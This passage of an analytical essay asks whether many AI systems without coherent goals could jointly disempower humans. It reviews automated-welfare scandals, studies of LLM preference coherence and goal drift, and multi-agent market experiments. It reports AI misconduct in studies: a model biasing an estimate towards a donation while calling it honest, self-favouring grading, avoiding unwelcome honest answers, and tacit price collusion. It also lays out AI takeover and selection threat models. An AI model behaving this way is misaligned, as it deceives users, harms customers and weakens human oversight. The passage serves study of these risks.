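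In both countries, so many people shared responsibility that each could leave the problem to someone else. Dutch politicians demanded a hard line on fraud, the tax authority adopted a harsh reading of the law, and judges deferred to it. In Australia, one department ran the averaging while another was responsible for the policy behind it. The software made this easier because it could send thousands of demands without any official deciding that a particular person owed the money.

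Elections did not stop either scheme. Australians voted in 2016 and 2019 while Robodebt was running, and the same coalition won both times. The Dutch held three general elections between 2010 and 2017. Most voters had never received a demand and probably knew little about the people who had. Courts, journalists and individual members of parliament were better placed to act because they could start from a single well-documented case.

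All of these were people, so neither affair shows what would have happened if AI had also heard the appeals and written the news. The outcome might not have been worse. Human oversight failed for four years in Australia and for more than a decade in the Netherlands. An automated auditor with a handful of sample cases could have found the averaging error almost immediately, and it would have had no career to protect. But somebody would still have had to ask for the audit, publish the result and force the department to respond. If the auditor had made the same false assumption about steady earnings, it would have approved the calculation.

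Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. These measures would address much of what went wrong, as long as the reviewers were independent enough to overrule the agency.

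### How far governments have handed decisions to AI

Governments are using AI much more, but a person usually remains formally in charge. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that eleven federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These totals include ordinary office tools, so they are poor evidence of how many decisions AI makes.

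Some projects bring AI closer to government decisions. In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a six-state trial in which contractors use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary. Only a human clinician can issue a refusal, but the contractors receive a share of the savings. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and amend its laws. That September, Albania's prime minister presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, although the official decree made him responsible for the system.

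Requiring a human signature may give people little control in such arrangements. The Dutch officials who checked high-risk applications had the formal power to disagree with the model but did not know why it had flagged a family. A clinician or minister with little time and no other source of information could be in much the same position.

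## Do AI systems have stable goals, and would competition give them some?

Goal-less control assumes that the AI systems running firms and ministries have no stable goal of their own. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how close today's systems come to having one. Nearly all of this work concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents. When these researchers write that a model "prefers" something, they mean that the model tends to choose it, whether or not it feels anything.

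### Do models fail in a consistent direction?

A system that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing the wrong goal. One that makes a different mistake each time is probably not pursuing any goal very well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

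error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. If the correct answer is A and a model always picks B, all its error is bias. If it switches between B, C and D, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of total error that comes from variance.

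Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer answers were still more incoherent than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

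The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

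A rising share of variance does not have to mean that a model has become less consistent. Suppose a larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds than a smaller one:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |

The larger model's answers vary half as much, yet its error-incoherence doubles because its bias fell by an even larger proportion. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the measure can give counterintuitive results, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. The finding about longer answers to the same question is probably more reliable, because accuracy was similar in both groups.

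These tests also leave out an important source of consistent error, which is training that aims a model at the wrong target. All the tests had a clear correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues think training had not mis-aimed the models in this way. Where it does, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because the other errors would shrink. Christiano's worry about measurable stand-ins concerns this kind of bias. For example, a police system that reliably reduced reported crime but not actual crime would have high bias and very little variance.

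### Do their choices fit together?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied models' choices instead of their errors. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model is incoherent if its choices form a cycle, so that it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes.

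For each model, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function, which scores every outcome so that higher scores predict the model's choices. These functions fit larger models better. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Some scores were disturbing, such as those implying that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

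Forcing a model to choose can produce a preference where there was none. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Graham and colleagues also cite studies in which models' answers changed when the formatting was altered in meaningless ways, or when the models could answer a political questionnaire in their own words.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stay consistent when the options change. A model that would rather protect a wetland than cut a tax, for example, should not switch to the tax cut because the wetland has become richer in wildlife. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed if its support for an outcome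 never fell as the outcome improved. On average, models passed about 60% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, passed 80% of the time.

Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 59% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74%. Reasoning improved the scores of every size of GPT-5.4 and more than doubled the smallest model's score. The models could tell which versions were better, since they ordered them correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. But the test is strict, because a single small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, so the models seem to have rankings, though imperfect ones.

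In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer. The same trend in choices between professional tasks became weak and statistically insignificant once the researchers excluded models that tended to pick an option because of its position. The models avoided long tedious jobs more than long creative ones, and also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Their developers probably did not train them to do either.

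These preferences about work are far from being goals for the world. Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time and some tools. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Neither activity looks like a long-term project, but the sessions lasted at most ten turns, which left little time for one.

The most recent results come from Graham and colleagues, who tested OpenAI and Anthropic models up to Claude Fable in October 2026. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, put each to every model 20 times, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. The frontier models averaged 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions got the same position all 20 times. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim that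 a good score proves a model coherent.

Specialised models did much worse. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on answers matching Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" An economy of narrowly trained systems might therefore be less coherent than the best chatbots suggest. However, these models had odd or harmful training data, and when Graham and colleagues mixed in ordinary data in two milder cases, the models became consistent again.

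### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that a utility function predicted about 94% of seven models' choices in new comparisons. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

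A panel of AI judges, who did not know which work was which, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since work won 77% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman told the models how important it was to do well. Work for a clearly harmful cause won only about 40% of the time against work for no stated cause, so the models' values did sometimes affect how well they worked.

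*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment. The models seemed to give both more weight when they answered standard survey-style questions than when they played strategic games.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on a certain side of a threshold. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising until it reached 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold for the donation. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called the estimate honest. Claude models also gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was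 thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, than in OpenAI. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

Many of these biases were small, and Betley and colleagues did not test high-stakes work. But small biases could matter a lot under goal-less control, because copies of a few models might make millions of decisions. If a model shifted one hiring decision in a hundred towards a certain kind of applicant, it would shift about 10,000 in a million. Such a bias would not require a plan, and it would not amount to a coherent goal, because the model would not try something else if the shifts had no effect.

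### Do agents stick to a goal over a long task?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. Their drift score is the share of the budget that an agent diverts from its goal, compared with a run without pressure. When the goal was stated briefly, agents told to maximise profits scored 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced the drift.

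Changing goals partway was harder. In another version, agents had to pursue profits for a while as a means to cutting emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of seeking profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents failed to sell the profitable but polluting stocks they already held more often than they bought new polluting ones.

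The agents apparently drifted because they copied the pattern of their own past behaviour, and the length of the task did not seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they filled it with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. However, most of the correlations supporting the copying explanation were not statistically significant.

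In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, every model resisted the pressure almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions halfway through, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on as before.

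These models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may well do better. If the weakness persists, an AI-run company could keep following a policy that nobody wants anymore, because each new agent reads the files and does what the previous one did. Outsiders could easily think the company was determined to keep the policy.

In systems with several agents, a narrow task can also displace the goal it was meant to serve. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that an agent that checks other agents' work may reject results that are already good enough, because its role is to approve only answers that are beyond doubt. This resembles, on a small scale, an economy in which every part does its job but the whole doesn't achieve what those jobs were for.

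### How these findings can all be true

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Graham and colleagues measure consistency across all of a model's answers, while Hägele and colleagues measure how much of its error is random rather than systematic. A model that is right 99% of the time and fails at random otherwise would be highly consistent by the first measure and highly incoherent by the second.

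Consistent answers to single questions are also weak evidence that an AI will stay consistent over a task with hundreds of steps. An agent that does what its goal requires 99% of the time at each step would look reliable in a questionnaire, but it would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a lapse. Lapses matter less if the agent notices them and returns to its goal, because it can then still pursue that goal for years. If it copies its own mistakes instead, it may never return. Error correction is therefore at least as important for coherence as getting each step right.

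Organisations can supply some of that correction. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias unchanged. If a single answer has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, 75% of its error is variance. For an average of ten answers, the variance falls to 0.03, or 23% of the error. A company that had ten copies of a model vote on each decision could therefore behave more consistently than any one copy, and most of its remaining mistakes could come from the bias the copies share. Voting works less well for actions that nobody can undo.

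The experiments suggest that today's models have fairly stable tendencies and can pursue an assigned goal for quite a long time. There is much less evidence that any of them has a goal of its own that guides its behaviour across different settings. It therefore seems possible for systems like these to keep humans powerless without having a coherent goal, though competition might give them one.

### Would competition favour systems with goals?

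The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people could not stay safe by building only tools, which make predictions and leave the actions to humans. Agents, which act on their own, would be faster and cheaper, so companies would adopt them. They would also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can also decide which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

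The spread of AI agents since then fits Gwern's argument well, but an agent need not have a coherent goal. Software that books freight, handles delays and renegotiates prices without asking anyone is an agent, yet it may have no aim beyond its current shipment. The argument explains why companies would want systems that act and, to some extent, why they would want systems that keep running for a long time. It does not show that those systems would pursue the same aim in politics as in freight.

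In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Utility Engineering*, argued more broadly that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that gained resources, deceived people when that helped them and were hard to shut down. Selection here means that organisations or systems that survive and grow displace those that do not, whether or not anyone intends it. It requires only that systems differ, that new ones resemble the ones they come from, and that some kinds spread more than others. Hendrycks argued that AI would meet all three conditions.

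For now, people do most of the selecting, and they can select against such traits. For example, a customer who catches an agent lying can switch to another supplier. Hendrycks's argument is stronger if AI systems choose the next systems, or if customers cannot detect the deception. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a related tendency by testing whether models preferred outcomes in which similar AIs multiplied. They found a moderate correlation, which they call preliminary. It came from stated choices, so Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to treat it cautiously.

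### Habits that work without an aim

Selection can also favour useful behaviour without producing anything that aims at the result. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that the firms that survived competition could look as if they had maximised profits even if none of them had known how. Some would have survived because their practices happened to suit the conditions. An automated company with a standing rule to reinvest its earnings would similarly outgrow one that paid them out, even though the rule did not include growth as a goal.

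The two kinds of company would respond differently to a new obstacle, such as a heavy tax on reinvested profits. The company with the rule would keep reinvesting and grow more slowly, while one that aimed to grow might move abroad, lobby against the tax or disguise its spending. Competition should therefore select most strongly for real goals where conditions change quickly and in unfamiliar ways, as they probably would in a highly automated economy. In a stable environment, good habits might be enough and require fewer resources.

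Even when selection produces creatures with goals, those goals need not match what selection favoured. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception, because they evolved a mix of desires for things such as food, sex and status. Competition among AI systems might similarly produce many agents with mixed and partly conflicting aims. Such a world would have more goals than most writers imagine when they discuss goal-less control, but it would still have no coherent controller.

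### Copies that act as one

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how competition could go further and join many minds into a single agent. The minds are emulations, software copies of human brains that behave like the originals. A superorganism is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

That willingness would be very profitable. An employer could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards, which Shulman thought might multiply its productivity several times over. The employer could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

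Competition would then favor superorganisms. Emulations are cheap to copy, so their numbers would grow until wages only just covered the cost of the computers they ran on. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computing power. A country could ban them, but it might fall behind countries that did not. Superorganisms could also accept terrible losses in a war. Shulman argued that if a surprise attack destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of the attacking superorganism's population, the superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and regard the loss as routine.

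Superorganisms would also be unusually coherent. Replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period would stop its values from drifting, and copies with identical values could trust one another without contracts or courts. Regular replacement could also help a single agent preserve a fixed goal for a very long time.

Language models already resemble Shulman's emulations in that thousands of copies run at once and most stop when their task is done. He argues that emulations need loyalty to a group because human-like minds would otherwise resist deletion. If language models generally don't resist it, their owners can get most of the productivity without giving the copies a shared aim, so competition is less likely to create one than his argument suggests. Copies that work for competing companies also have conflicting tasks.

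Loyalty might still help AI systems coordinate, and there are faint signs of something like favouritism, though they fall far short of self-sacrifice for a common cause. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade text that all came from one model but carried different labels. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as an old Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

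### Could rivals keep one another in check?

Even if competition produced coherent agents, none would necessarily take control. Each would have a reason to stop any other from becoming dominant, and the weaker ones could ally against the strongest. Whether they succeeded would depend partly on how large a lead one agent could gain before the others reacted.

Shulman's emulation economy might double in size every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, a power three months ahead of its rivals would be about 20 times their size. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of an economy that grows 18% a year, the same lead would make it only about 4% larger. A single breakthrough in weapons or hacking could matter more than size, but a balance between rivals looks much more plausible if growth is closer to the slower rate.

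Rivals could also end their competition by agreement. Shulman suggested that superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from every side. The teams could regularly return to an earlier saved state so that inspectors could not carry secrets home. He thought emulations would have good reason to make such a treaty, because unrestrained competition might otherwise force them to adopt risky changes to their minds. Many such agreements could together create a single world authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

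A singleton of this kind might not have a coherent goal. A treaty that only banned certain weapons and limited copying would restrict the parties without giving them a common purpose. If they also agreed on what to do with the world's resources, and built institutions that could not revise that agreement, the result would be much closer to rule by one agent with a fixed goal.

### A passing stage?

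Humans might therefore lose control to many narrow AI systems that have no coherent goal, and those systems might later lose it to an AI with a coherent goal, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.

For this not to happen, companies would have to be able to get systems that persist at narrow tasks without pursuing one aim across many settings. Experiments so far give some hope that they can, since models have become better at sticking to an assigned goal without showing much sign of pursuing aims of their own. Any agents that did acquire broader aims would have to remain too evenly matched, or too closely watched, for one of them to take over. And if they made peace, their agreement could not give them a shared and permanent goal.

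All of this would also have to remain true for as long as goal-less control lasted. Suppose a coherent controller has a 0.1% chance of emerging in any year. Goal-less control would then have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. To last much longer, it would need a much smaller yearly risk, or one that declined as the systems got better at spotting and stopping would-be rulers. But systems that did this reliably in every new situation for thousands of years would have something very like a stable goal.

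## Can many AI systems produce a lasting order that none of them aims at?

AI systems without coherent goals could keep humans powerless only if many of them together maintained a stable pattern that none of them was trying to produce. Researchers have created such patterns on a small scale in simulated auctions, guessing games and shops. The best-known experiment predates language models, and its traders had no aims.

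### Traders that bid at random

Stock exchanges and many other markets use a double auction. Buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people who trade this way settle near the price that economic theory predicts, even though each knows only what the good is worth to them. One possible explanation is that they are skilled at seeking profit.

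Gode and Sunder (1993) tested this explanation by replacing the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. When the programs could not buy for more than the good was worth to them or sell for less than it cost them, they achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders. Without this limit, prices looked like random noise and traders often lost money, as *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) recounts.

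A small auction shows why the limit matters so much. Suppose six traders each want to buy or sell one crate of apples:

| Buyer | Most they can pay | Seller | Least they can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | Dee | $2 |
| Ben | $8 | Eve | $5 |
| Cal | $4 | Fay | $9 |

The group gains most if Ann and Ben buy from Dee and Eve. Crates that cost $7 then go to people who value them at $18, for a total gain of $11. Cal and Fay should not trade.

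If everyone ignores their limits and names random prices between $0 and $12, all six will eventually trade. However they pair up, the crates cost the sellers $16 in total and are worth $22 in total to the buyers, so the gain is $6, or 55% of the maximum.

Now suppose they keep to their limits but still choose at random. Ann bids anything up to $10, Ben up to $8 and Cal up to $4. If each bids once, Cal's bid is the highest only about 7% of the time. Fay, who has to ask for at least $9, has the lowest ask only about 4% of the time. The right traders therefore tend to trade, although none of them is looking for the right partner. If Ann buys from Dee, for example, the only possible trade left is between Ben and Eve. The outcome can still be poor, because if Cal bought from Dee first, the group could gain at most $7.

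Later work found that this result depends on the details of the market. In the original set-up, each trade cleared the old offers and traders made new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops this rule and finds that the limit alone no longer makes the market efficient. Traders that learn then do much better than random ones, whereas in the original set-up learning slightly reduced efficiency. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* finds that random traders are also significantly less efficient than people in a series of connected markets. This seriously limits how well the result applies to an AI-run economy, which would consist of connected markets, such as those for ore, steel and robots.

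Efficiency also doesn't measure who gains. In Gode and Sunder's markets, individual traders' profits were further from what theory predicts than in human markets, though total profits were about the same. A market could be perfectly efficient by this measure even if all the gains went to automated firms and none to people.

### When the traders are language models

More capable traders can make the same kind of market work worse. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all run by the same language model. They told each agent to maximise its own profit. The best possible result in each round was six trades at around $2, with a total gain of $7.50.

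Markets run by GPT-5.4 achieved between 36% and 67% of the possible gains, depending on the round, and those run by Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved between 58% and 83%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, improving from 79% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. Even then, its prices varied about three times as much as those of Smith's human traders.

The agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, to keep as much profit as possible. GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused to trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed, and many rounds reached the 300-turn limit first. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. Their auctions also differed from Gode and Sunder's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

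These experiments are a rough test of Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process. The market worked almost as well when random programs replaced people, as the idea predicts, but it often worked much worse when language models replaced them. A process can therefore be robust to one change of participants and not to another, and it is hard to know which changes it will withstand without testing them.

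The order also depended largely on the rules. Gode and Sunder's programs stayed within their budgets because the experimenters had built in the limit. In a real market, banks and courts do something similar by refusing payments and enforcing debts. An AI-run economy could have the same kind of order only if something kept enforcing its rules.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Language models can also develop rules of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five games but did not know it belonged to a group.

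With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the 15th round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed. Each agent was only trying to match its current partner, and none was trying to establish a common letter. Once a group had agreed, it kept its letter for as long as the researchers watched.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when the agents showed no preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time on its first turn, which is indistinguishable from an even split. It nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

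The difference appeared on the third turn, among agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry made M more common, which made it more likely to succeed, until the whole group used it.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. The agents' first choices were unbiased, but each agent reacted unevenly to certain histories. A tester could in principle find this by giving a single agent the right history, but nobody would know which histories to try, and the number of possible histories grows quickly as the game gets more complicated.

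The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other letter whatever happened. How many it took to convert the rest varied enormously:

- With Llama 3, a committed minority of 2% could overturn the weaker convention. In a group of 48, that is a single agent.
- With Llama 2, it took 67% to overturn the stronger convention, so a minority could not do it at all.
- With Llama 3.1, the group abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents.

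An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 rounds for the change with most of the models, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

These groups are much simpler than an economy. Every agent in a group ran the same model, and an agent that switched letters lost only a few points. Automated firms that all used one contract format or payment system would have to rebuild software to change it, which would probably make the convention last longer. The committed agents also played the game themselves, whereas people shut out of a market would have no trading partners to convert unless AI systems inside it still acted for them.

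### High prices without an agreement

The prices that automated sellers settle on affect their customers, whereas the winning letter affects no one outside the game. Economists compare such prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one sellers reach when each maximizes its immediate profit, given the other's price. The monopoly price is the one that would maximize their combined profit, as if they were a single company.

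Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much profit each choice will bring over time. They learned something like a system of rewards and punishments, in which one seller would lower its prices for a while after the other cut its own. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

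Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents competing products and told each to maximise its own long-run profit. The agents set prices for 300 periods and could see each other's past prices, but had no other way to communicate. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both.

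The wording made a large difference. One version reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other repeated the importance of profit instead, and it led to substantially higher prices and total profits close to a monopoly's. When the researchers repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

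Part of the reason seems to be that the agents avoided price wars. When Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Actual retaliation was mild. With the wording that led to the highest prices, a ten-cent cut by one seller was associated with a drop of about one cent in the other's next price.

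High prices do not always mean that sellers are cooperating. Struski and colleagues point out that their agents often missed the competitive price for other reasons, such as holding out for one more cent. The cause hardly matters to customers, but it does affect how long the high prices might last. A new competitor would probably affect prices kept high by fear of retaliation differently from prices kept high by stubborn bargaining.

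### What breaks the high prices

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well such pricing survives when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it had to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
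| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its competitor than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened the pattern, as did having more than three sellers. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues likewise found that prices stayed above the competitive level even when the two sellers had different instructions. Variety among AI systems may therefore protect customers only if the systems differ in how they learn, what they can see or how far ahead they plan.

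The way a company runs its agent can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs drove prices down close to cost. Language model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period and could see all their competitors' past prices. But they drove prices down when they received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan only every 25 periods.

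Bichler and colleagues also paired agents with different set-ups. In some of these markets, one agent set a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. From time to time, the first agent cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but they stayed above cost. A lasting order can therefore be a repeating cycle, which an observer looking only for stable prices would miss.

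Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), as reported by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing software raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This evidence from a real market fits the laboratory finding that sellers that differ from one another disrupt the pattern. It also suggests that the effect could arrive late in the spread of automation. Petrol prices in a town might stay the same while most of its stations switch to software, then rise once the last one does.

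Of these experiments, the ones on pricing have the most obvious losers, but their results are also the closest to what the agents were aiming for. Each agent had instructions to earn a high profit over time, and high prices served that purpose. No agent had to care about the market as a whole or want customers to be worse off. Automated firms could likewise exclude people without wanting to harm them, if trading with other firms were more profitable.

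### Whole markets of AI agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a larger and more varied market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each had its own AI agent. A customer's agent might look for restaurants that served empanadas and had free parking, ask several about their menus, and then pay for an order.

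When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food, even though no agent aimed to reward speed over quality.

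These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Agents also did not learn from earlier sales, and slow businesses did not close, so the experiment shows what the market would reward but not how businesses would change in response.

*Diagon* (2026) adds that missing step. Its agents pay one another to do intellectual work, and the market removes those that lose money and copies those that succeed. This is selection in Hendrycks's sense, although here the experimenters wrote the rule that decides which agents survive. Without being told to, some agents came to specialise in offering jobs and others in doing them, and pairs began to trade work back and forth. Small changes to the rules sometimes altered the pattern of trade across the whole market in ways nobody had intended.

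Selection could also concentrate wealth. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a simulation of trade among 20 competing agents, a few steadily built up capital while most struggled to break even. But the simulation had only six time steps, too few to show whether the same agents would have stayed ahead. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes financial markets with 20 to 24 agents.

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which ran for a week in December 2025, was the closest thing to a real market of this kind. NDTV reported that Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees, then bought and sold belongings for them with a budget of $100 per employee. The agents made 186 deals, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Nobody was shut out of this market. The agents worked from what the employees had told them they wanted, and the employees handed over the goods themselves.

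### Why these results say little about permanence

People supplied the computers for all of these systems, wrote the rules, decided what counted as success and could stop the experiments at any time. No agent could change its market's rules or had to secure its own electricity. In an AI-run economy, the systems that traded would also have to maintain the power stations, settle disputes and replace worn-out machines. A pattern that is stable while people do this work might not last without them.

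None of the experiments included people who had lost their place in a market and were trying to get it back. The closest substitute is the committed minority in Ashery and colleagues' game, whose success depended heavily on the model and the convention. Many systems can create an order that none of them aims at, but these experiments do not show whether an order that excluded people would survive their efforts to change it.

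The short runs also weaken any claim that a pattern is permanent. A pattern's hazard rate is the chance in each period that it will end, given that it has lasted so far. A pattern with a hazard rate of 1% lasts 100 periods on average, but it has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 periods, the run length Fish and colleagues used. If a pattern survives one such run, that is therefore weak evidence against a hazard rate of 1%.

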